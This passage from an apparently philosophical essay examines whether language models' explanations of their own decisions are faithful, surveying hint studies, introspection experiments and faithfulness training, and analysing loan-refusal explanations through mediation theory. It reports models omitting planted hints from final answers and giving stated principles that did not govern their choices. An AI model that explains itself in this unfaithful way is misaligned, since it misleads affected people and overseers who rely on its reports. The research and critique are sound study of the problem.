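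By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that answers are shorter than the reasoning and leave most of it out. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would often not learn that, for example, a loan officer's remark had changed the outcome.

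### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that omits a planted hint may still be a good guide to how the model usually decides. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly based on real records. For example, a model would judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Five observer models would then predict its answer for another patient whose record differed in one or two features.

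The explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain was much smaller for moral dilemmas (6.0% of the possible improvement) than for diabetes diagnoses (42.8%).

A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations provided 35.9% of the possible improvement and other models' explanations 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage appeared in all five families of models, so it is probably real, but it is small. A different model that had seen only the question and the answer could provide between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Self-explanations therefore seem to be useful mostly because they convey general knowledge about how a competent model would judge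 such cases.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. The model let the car continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model made the car swerve.

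This study and the January hint study both tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the hint study, GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0% of ordinary trials, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43.0%. But in this study, their explanations misled all five observers at similar rates, 7.7% and 5.8%. Only two models were in both studies, but it makes sense that a model could do well on one test and poorly on the other. A lender's model could accurately explain how it weighs loan length and account balance, but never mention that a note in the file saying "I'd turn this one down" had influenced its decision.

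Mayne and colleagues think hint tests will become useless as models improve, because better models will no longer follow the hints. In December 2025, Mehta found that models still followed hints about a user's opinion 45.5% of the time.

The newest models in either study, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025. Their developers have since released stronger models, but these may not explain themselves better. In the prediction study, larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Developers may not know whether their newer models explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company says it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

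### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes. But a language model can give different answers to an identical input, and even a missing comma can change its answer. It may also rely on general knowledge when the evidence is gone. For example, it may still classify a text as positive or negative when the text no longer contains any words that express a feeling.

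These are good reasons not to rely on a single run, but researchers can deal with most of them. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that, because its answers varied, even an ideal observer could achieve only 77.8% of the possible improvement. The model's explanations provided 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Researchers can measure sensitivity to wording by making a harmless edit of the same size. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that if a model keeps its answer after losing the words its explanation cited, that counts against the explanation.

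Another of their objections, that asking a model for an explanation can change its answer, is harder to rebut. The decision the model explains may not be the one it would otherwise have made. A lender that tests its model with explanations switched on but uses it with them switched off is in effect testing a different system from the one it uses.

### Reports about internal states

Experiments on introspection suggest that language models have some access to the processes that generate their outputs, although Herrewijnen and colleagues maintain that they have none.

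*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a genuine introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. A model might correctly write that it is a transformer only because it learned this from its training data, which would not meet the causal condition. The model also must not have inferred its state by reading its own earlier output, and it must register the state internally before reporting it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

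In the main experiment, Lindsey recorded the activity that a concept produces inside a Claude model, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

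Another of these experiments comes closer to testing an explanation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the concept of bread to Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its own output therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text, so tampering with that state can make the account false.

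*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the same ability to detect injected concepts in open-weight models and traces it to the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought 42.3% of the time when there was none, about as often as when there was one. Afterwards it made no false reports with the standard prompt, but it also missed most injections. The researchers suspected that the training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal signal associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. They also found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms.

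Reporting an active concept is far from explaining a decision. A model that can sometimes report that the concept of bread is active inside it may still be quite wrong about why it rejected a loan application.

Reports about internal states can also follow the wording of a prompt. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a data-submission task that was secretly impossible. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 at every step. They could use a tool described as resetting them to a neutral state and relieving "strain", although it did nothing for the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. Telling the models to ignore such language did not suppress the drop in two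 of the four.

*Semantic invariance* is the requirement that a report stay the same when only the wording around it changes. Here the state of the task stayed the same, but the tool's description may have changed the models' internal states, as Szeider acknowledges. In that case, the lower ratings could have been accurate. The models also decided when to use the tool, and if they tended to use it when their ratings were unusually high, some of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The safest practical conclusion is that if a model working on a long task reports that it is now "cautiously optimistic", nobody should take this as evidence that the work is going better.

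### Training models to explain themselves accurately

If training affects what models report about themselves, it might also make their explanations more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, the model has to say why Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The researchers rewarded the models for explanations that followed this rule.

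Faithfulness here is the correlation between whether the inserted words changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned them. A correlation of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means they always go together. Training raised the correlation from nearly 0 to as much as 0.664, and to as much as 0.691 on kinds of questions not included in the training.

The researchers also trained the models only to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became about as good at this, with correlations above 0.66, but their explanations still tended not to mention the words that mattered. Evidently, a model that can identify an influence won't necessarily mention it when asked to explain its answer.

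The improvement was also fairly narrow. The researchers inserted either random words or remarks about what the user believes, and training on one kind of insertion brought little improvement on the other. Llama improved somewhat on remarks about users' beliefs after training on random words, but Qwen3 did not. A lender that trained its model to disclose the influence of applicants' names, for example, couldn't assume it would also disclose the influence of their postcodes.

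The reward could also change the model's answers. It depends on whether the explanation matches what affected the answer, so a model can earn it either by describing its influences more accurately or by changing what influences its answers. Cheah and colleagues checked for other shortcuts, such as writing very short explanations or copying the question. But a higher correlation doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to describe the decisions it was already making.

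## Where mediation theory strains when the system writes the explanation

Engineers decided how SHAP would turn a model's scores into numbers, but no one chose the sentences a language model would write when an applicant asks why it refused them a loan. Mediation theory developed around telescopes and ultrasound scanners, so it might seem unable to account for an explanation without a human author.

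Mediation theory can account for an explanation whose wording nobody planned. In the ultrasound paper, Verbeek holds that the combined intentionality of people and technologies goes beyond what designers or users "explicitly delegated" to the devices. The theory already covers other unplanned effects, such as microwave ovens leading families to eat separately. Its difficulties concern the connection between the explanation and the model it explains.

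### A reading that changes with the question

A mercury thermometer translates temperature into length in a fixed way, because mercury expands by a predictable amount as it warms. Its maker can calibrate it by putting it in melting ice and marking 0 °C at the top of the column. ChatGPT has no such scale. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, point out that ChatGPT alters its output to suit the prompt. They suspect that it also draws on what the prompt suggests about the user, such as where they live or how educated they are.

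A thermometer's reading is a function of the temperature, *f*(*T*), whereas a self-explanation *z* is a draw from *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *q*), where *x* is the application, *ŷ* is the decision and *q* is the applicant's question as worded. Suppose two applicants submit identical applications, and one asks, "Was it because of my age?" while the other asks, "It wasn't my age, was it?" The model could answer the first that age played a part and the second that it didn't, in which case at least one of the explanations would be false.

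Variation isn't always a fault, though. A doctor describes a fracture differently to a surgeon and to a child, and both descriptions can be true. A lender could also remove the variation by always asking the model the same question and always taking its most probable next token. The explanation would then be repeatable, but it could still be wrong, like the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20 °C. A thermometer can be checked against melting ice, but the lender has no equivalent reference for the explanation. Researchers can supply one by changing the application and seeing whether the decision changes, but explanations that pass this check with one wording of the question may fail it with another.

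### A system that reports on itself

In Ihde's schema I → (technology–world), someone might read a thermometer to learn about the weather, which is separate from the thermometer. When a language model explains its own refusal, the same system is both the technology being read and the part of the world it describes.

Self-reports from ordinary devices pose no philosophical problem. A smoke alarm chirps when its battery runs low because engineers gave it a circuit that measures the battery's voltage, and that circuit is separate from the battery. Engineers did not build language models with a comparable mechanism for measuring why they refused a loan. The experiments with injected concepts suggest that some models can register their internal states, but only unreliably.

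There is also still something to explain, because the model computes a refusal at one moment and writes the explanation later. We can call the model at these two moments model₁ and model₂. Normally they have the same parameters and perform different computations. But if the lender has updated the model since the refusal, their parameters also differ, and the applicant is asking one model to explain a refusal that another computed.

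The more serious consequence is that the explanation doesn't provide the independent check that a second instrument gives astronomers. Suppose a model refuses a loan because a loan officer's note in the file reads "I'd turn this one down". Whatever made the model give the note too much weight is probably still there when it writes the explanation from the same file. The explanation may present the officer's hunch as a respectable concern about the account balance. Asking the same model to check its explanation is a weak safeguard, because the check may go wrong in the same way.

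### Text that does some of the work

Removing a model's reasoning text can change its answer, because the model computes the answer partly from that text. This makes the text different from a thermometer, which doesn't affect the weather it measures.

Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper may write down 282 and 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. If another person changes 1,410 to 1,510 before the addition, the result will be 1,792, because the written lines are part of the calculation. Anyone who reads those lines sees some of the process itself, and so does a person who reads a model's reasoning text. In this respect, Ihde's schema puts the reader too far from the model.

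However, the person with the pencil might have remembered the answer and written out the working only to please a teacher, and the page would look the same. Similarly, reasoning text can be part of the process and still leave out something that mattered more, such as a planted hint. Some of its sentences may also not affect the answer.

### Explanations that alter the model

When developers train a model on its explanations, the explanations influence the model's internals. The explanations can then match the internals the way a thermostat's setting matches a room's temperature, by changing it, whereas a thermometer matches the temperature by responding to it. The faithfulness training by Cheah and colleagues may have made the explanations reflect the internals more accurately, or it may have changed the internals to fit the explanations.

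Training that changes a model to fit its explanations isn't necessarily bad. A lender might welcome a model that no longer responds to any factor left out of its explanations. But the lender would need to test the model again for accuracy and discrimination, because the earlier tests were done before the training changed it.

*Materiality and Machinic Embodiment* (Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, 2025) describes a wider loop, in which users train ChatGPT with their input while they form new habits of chatting with it. Users train it only indirectly, however. What someone types changes the text the model is processing, but the model's parameters change only if the company later trains it on such conversations or adjusts it in response to them.

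In these loops, explaining the model helps make it what it is, which is as close as AI explanations come to Verbeek's co-constitution. But the loops don't support the constitutive reading, because each round of training begins with one definite set of parameters and ends with another. An explanation of a loan refusal in May can therefore be right or wrong about the model the lender used in May.

### Reading a display and believing a witness

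In apps built on GPT-2 and GPT-3, users typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann describe how ChatGPT's interface hid this procedure by looking like electronic chat. People brought their habits from messaging one another, and some feel inclined to type "thank you" after a helpful reply.

To an applicant, an explanation in a chat window looks like *testimony*, the kind of information people get from a witness or a loan officer. Testimony can fail because the speaker lacks competence, as when a loan officer doesn't know why the bank refused the loan. Unlike a thermometer reading, which can be inaccurate but not dishonest, testimony can also fail because the speaker lacks sincerity, as when the officer knows the reason but gives a different one.

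It is doubtful that a language model can lie. Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that algorithms have learned to participate in communication without understanding its content. If that is right, a model can't be insincere in the ordinary sense, which requires believing one thing and saying another.

Something like the distinction between competence and sincerity remains, though. The models that learned to predict what would change their answers still tended not to mention it in their explanations, which leaves the applicant badly informed whatever the reason. The omission would look like concealment in a person, but in a model it may only mean that training on one task didn't carry over to another.

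Readers also lose some of their usual reasons for believing what they are told. A loan officer who invents reasons risks a complaint and perhaps their job, and an applicant can question the officer about a detail to see whether the explanation holds up. A language model has no job to lose, and questioning it about a detail changes *q*, so the applicant may get a new explanation instead of a test of the old one.

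### The schema for three kinds of explanation

Ihde's shorthand can describe these cases with one addition, a double arrow (⇒) that means "helps to cause".

| Explanation | Schema | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed attribution | I → (attribution–model) | The applicant reads a list of numbers to learn about something else, the model. | The baseline and the other choices behind the numbers |
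| Self-explanation | I → model₂ (–model₁) | The applicant deals with the system as a conversation partner, with the earlier decision in the background. | Whether the explanation depends on how model₁ reached its decision |
| Reasoning text | I → (reasoning text ⇒ answer) | The text the applicant reads helped to produce the answer. | Influences on the answer that never appear in the text |

The schema for a self-explanation has the form of an alterity relation. When an applicant stops chatting and studies the reply as evidence about the refusal, the relation becomes hermeneutic, I → (model₂–model₁). People probably switch between the two within a single conversation. Training on explanations would require another schema, explanation ⇒ model, which has no "I" because a scoring rule can reward explanations that nobody reads.

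Verbeek complained that Ihde's dash "blackboxes" the relation between a technology and the world. That omission matters little for a thermometer, since anyone can look up how mercury expands. When a model explains itself, however, the dash between model₂ and model₁ hides everything that would make the explanation faithful or unfaithful, so an accurate explanation and an invented one have the same diagram.

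### Treating the model as an interpreter

Several philosophers have tried to adapt the theory to generative AI. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren go furthest, proposing that ChatGPT is itself a hermeneutic agent. A thermometer's reader does all the interpreting, but on their account ChatGPT has to interpret the prompt and its training data before the user can read its output. They draw the relation as I → ChatGPT → (Data-)World, where the data-world is the world as represented in ChatGPT's data. They don't claim that ChatGPT understands text as people do. Their proposal requires only that its output be superficially meaningful in a way that works for everyday use.

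This proposal accounts well for how self-explanations vary from reader to reader. But an invented explanation can be just as meaningful in everyday use as an accurate one. In one of the paper's own examples, ChatGPT refused to provide a dataset of prompts that people had typed, but produced a *fake* dataset when asked for one, and another when asked again. The paper takes this as evidence of a creative ability with meaning. It is, but a model that can make up a convincing list of prompts can presumably also make up convincing reasons for refusing a loan.

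They also asked ChatGPT whether it could interpret the world, and it answered that it could not. They reply that humans had encoded how it speaks about itself, so "its own words are not necessarily representative of its abilities". This is a good reason to discount the denial, and it applies equally to what a model writes about its decisions.

Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, takes the more cautious view that generative AI interprets people's requests but understands nothing. He holds that understanding involves a feeling, like the one behind Archimedes' "Eureka!", and that computers can't feel. Even if this is right about understanding, it doesn't help to assess explanations. Thermometers give accurate readings without feeling anything, and people can feel they understand something when they have misunderstood it.

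Composite intentionality, in which a person is directed at the way a technology is directed at the world, looks more promising. It helps us ask whether a self-explanation responds to model₁'s computation or only to the kinds of reasons people usually give for refusing loans. But Verbeek designed the concept to cover both representation and invention. One of his examples is the photographer Wouter Hooijmans, who photographs landscapes at night with exposures of several hours, so that passing animals and ripples on a lake disappear and only what lasts remains. Another is the Dutch group De Realisten, who photograph identically shaped objects made of materials such as wood and bronze. Through 3D equipment, the viewer sees a realistic object that could not exist in everyday experience.

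Hooijmans's photographs omit parts of a landscape that was there, while De Realisten construct something new. Gallery visitors can learn which kind of image they are looking at from the label on the wall. An applicant reading a system's explanation of itself has no such label to show whether the explanation omits parts of a real process or constructs a new one, and the schema human → (technology → world) doesn't distinguish the two cases.

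Redaelli (2023), in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, connects the same idea with the question of who is responsible for what AI systems do. Redaelli (2025) returns to it in *Intentionality gap and preter-intentionality in generative artificial intelligence*, arguing that generative AI's behavior has become harder to trace back to the intentions of developers and users. The paper calls this behavior *preter-intentional*, meaning that it incorporates human intentions but goes beyond them, and denies that it is merely an unintended consequence. This describes where self-explanations come from better than attributing them to either humans or the machine alone. But accurate explanations can go beyond anyone's intentions as easily as invented ones, so calling an explanation preter-intentional does not show whether it is accurate.

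### Interfaces and conversations

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann locate what is new about ChatGPT in its interface. ChatGPT runs on the phones and laptops people already had, so an analysis of material devices alone would reveal little new. They introduce the term *active user interface* for software that acts as a conversation partner, and argue that such software inclines users toward an alterity relation. They also cite earlier research in which ChatGPT and Bing AI, when asked about their relation to users, tended to call it hermeneutic, whereas Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann consider the alterity relation most distinctive.

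Researchers could test this account by showing one group an explanation as a chat reply and another group the same words as a printed report, then comparing how readily the two groups accept it. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann report no such data, and they believe users know that the conversation partner isn't a person. Even if the chat format increases trust, it would do so for both true and false explanations.

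Rost's proposal of *co-disclosure* goes further. Its schema is Human ↔ LLM ↔ Computer, with arrows running both ways because the computer's functions take shape during the conversation. In Rost's main example, someone sketches a garden on a tablet. The system suggests plants and adds a slider that shows the garden in different seasons. When the user draws a rough oval for a pond, a note appears: "This depth may require filtration."

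An oval on a tablet has no depth, so the system must have supplied the pond's depth. This is harmless, perhaps even helpful, because the pond doesn't exist yet and the user can change it. Supplying a missing detail in an explanation of a refused loan would be fabrication. Co-disclosure suits things that people are still making, but the decision to refuse a loan has already been made when someone asks about it.

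The idea is more useful for what happens afterwards. A language model could respond to the applicant's question by building a slider for the length of the loan. If moving the slider reruns the model that made the decision, the applicant can find out whether 18 months would have been enough. They can't if the language model has only written a plausible result for each position, though the two sliders might look identical and both would fit Rost's schema.

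*Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"* (Mykhailov, 2025) summarizes Luca Possati's argument that mediation theorists have neglected breakdowns, for which Possati coined the term *anti-mediation*. Errors in AI systems can show people the limits of the technology, but only if someone notices them. An invented explanation is harder to notice than a broken hammer because it usually reads as smoothly as any other explanation.

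### Leaving the judgment to people

In *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, Longo and Kudina (2026) question whether access to a model's internals deserves so much attention. They argue that calls to open the black box confuse how an algorithm works with what is politically at stake in it. They compare this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's story of a visitor who sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. People can understand an algorithm politically without seeing its code, as when ride-hailing drivers learn to game surge pricing.

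They are right that publishing a model's parameters wouldn't show whether its decisions are fair. But the drivers' tactics work only if the drivers are right about how prices respond to their actions. People may not need to see an algorithm's code to judge it politically, but they do need some true beliefs about how it behaves.

Their main case is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, then dispute, edit and share the description. These people are unusually well placed to dispute it, because they know a great deal about themselves and have friends who can contradict ChatGPT. A loan applicant has no comparable knowledge of the lender's model.

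*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) gives the most practical advice, which is that a system should present several defensible readings and show which passages support each. This is meant to prevent *interpretive misplacement*, in which readers take a fluent output as settled without knowing its sources or the alternatives to it. Razeghi treats a language model's output as a candidate reading and reserves understanding and responsibility for people.

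This works well when the output is about a document. A lawyer who doubts a summary of a judgment can read the judgment. But a self-explanation describes a computation, so the reader has no source text to check, and several readings shown side by side could all be invented. A lender could still follow the spirit of the advice by attaching a test to each claim. Next to "the length of the loan was the main obstacle", the letter could report what the model decided when the lender reran the application at 36, 24 and 18 months. Unlike the revised schemas, this would help an applicant tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.

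### The people who still design the explanation

One could object that this exaggerates the novelty, because people still design self-explanations. Developers choose the training data and the behavior they reward. A lender writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the applicant types anything, and can use it to tell the model to be brief and never mention its internals. A company can also show users a summary in place of the full reasoning text. On this view, it is somewhat misleading to say that the system writes the explanation.

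The objection is right about responsibility. A bank that trains its call-centre staff is responsible for what they tell customers, even though it doesn't write each sentence. Similarly, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that developers can be epistemically responsible for how their AI systems process information, even when the systems are opaque. A lender that chooses to let a language model explain its refusals shouldn't be able to excuse a false explanation by pointing out that nobody wrote it.

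But developers can influence a system's explanations without being able to ensure that they are accurate. SHAP's developers defined what its numbers mean, so anyone can check an implementation against the definition. Claude's developers certainly shaped how it talks about arithmetic, but they had to trace its computation to find out that it doesn't add the way its explanations describe. Summarizing reasoning text adds another step where information can be lost.

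Peters also observes that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science without AI, since inductive conclusions can always turn out wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete transparency, but it is less reassuring about a self-explanation when the lender has never measured how often such explanations are wrong for its own loans.

### Whether a model can state its reasons

An applicant who asks why the model refused them usually wants a reason, meaning a consideration that the decision-maker thought counted in favor of refusal. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) argues that explanation methods for black-box models can't provide one, and considers two views of what a reason explanation is.

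On one view, reasons are states that cause a decision or dispose someone to make it. The random forest has such states, in a sense, since a branching rule about loan length helps to cause the refusal. But a person who acts for a reason also has a normative attitude: they treat the reason as counting in favor of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. A branching rule separates long loans from short ones without treating long loans as objectionable.

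On the other view, a reason explanation presents a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why a long loan should count against someone. The decision-maker must also have recognizable concerns and beliefs. SHAP numbers don't provide such answers, and the forest has no concerns. Graff concludes that these methods give other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and that calling their output reasons could lead users to rely on it too much.

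Graff names John Zerilli as a defender of the opposite view. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* holds that researchers have been broadly right to put interpretability before completeness, even though the resulting explanations often don't match how a network computes its predictions. In *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, a talk at the Collège de France, Logins (2025) proposed improving AI explanations by shifting from causes to reasons. But even if people find reasons more useful than causes, the model may not have any reasons.

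Graff's argument concerns methods that explain black-box models, and a language model that explains itself is a harder case. If asked why a long loan counts against the applicant, it can reply that more can go wrong in four years than in two. This meets part of the requirement that SHAP fails to meet. But the answers must also be accurate about the decision-maker, which is the familiar problem of faithfulness. In the dilemma about the car, GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures was an intelligible reason, but it did not govern the model's choices.

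Defenders of AI sometimes reply that people are just as opaque, and that we accept their simplified reasons anyway. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison. "Regulative" refers to the way people's reasons constrain their later decisions. If a loan officer tells one applicant that the bank never lends for more than three years on a low balance, the next applicant can hold the bank to that rule, and the officer may refuse a friend's application to stay consistent. Within a conversation, a model may stay consistent with a reason it has given because the text is still there, but in a new conversation the text is gone unless somebody has arranged to store it.

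Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasons to ask whether a language model that "explains" itself is giving reasons or only producing prose in the shape of reasons. On Brandom's account, to give a reason is to take on commitments. Someone who gives incompatible reasons can lose their entitlement to them, and has to repair or withdraw what they said.

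By Brandom's standard, the lender is a better candidate for giving reasons than the model. The lender can adopt the sentence "we refused because the loan was too long" as its own, check it against the model before sending the letter, and correct it if it is false. If the applicant reapplies for an 18-month loan and the lender refuses again, the applicant can quote the letter back to the lender.
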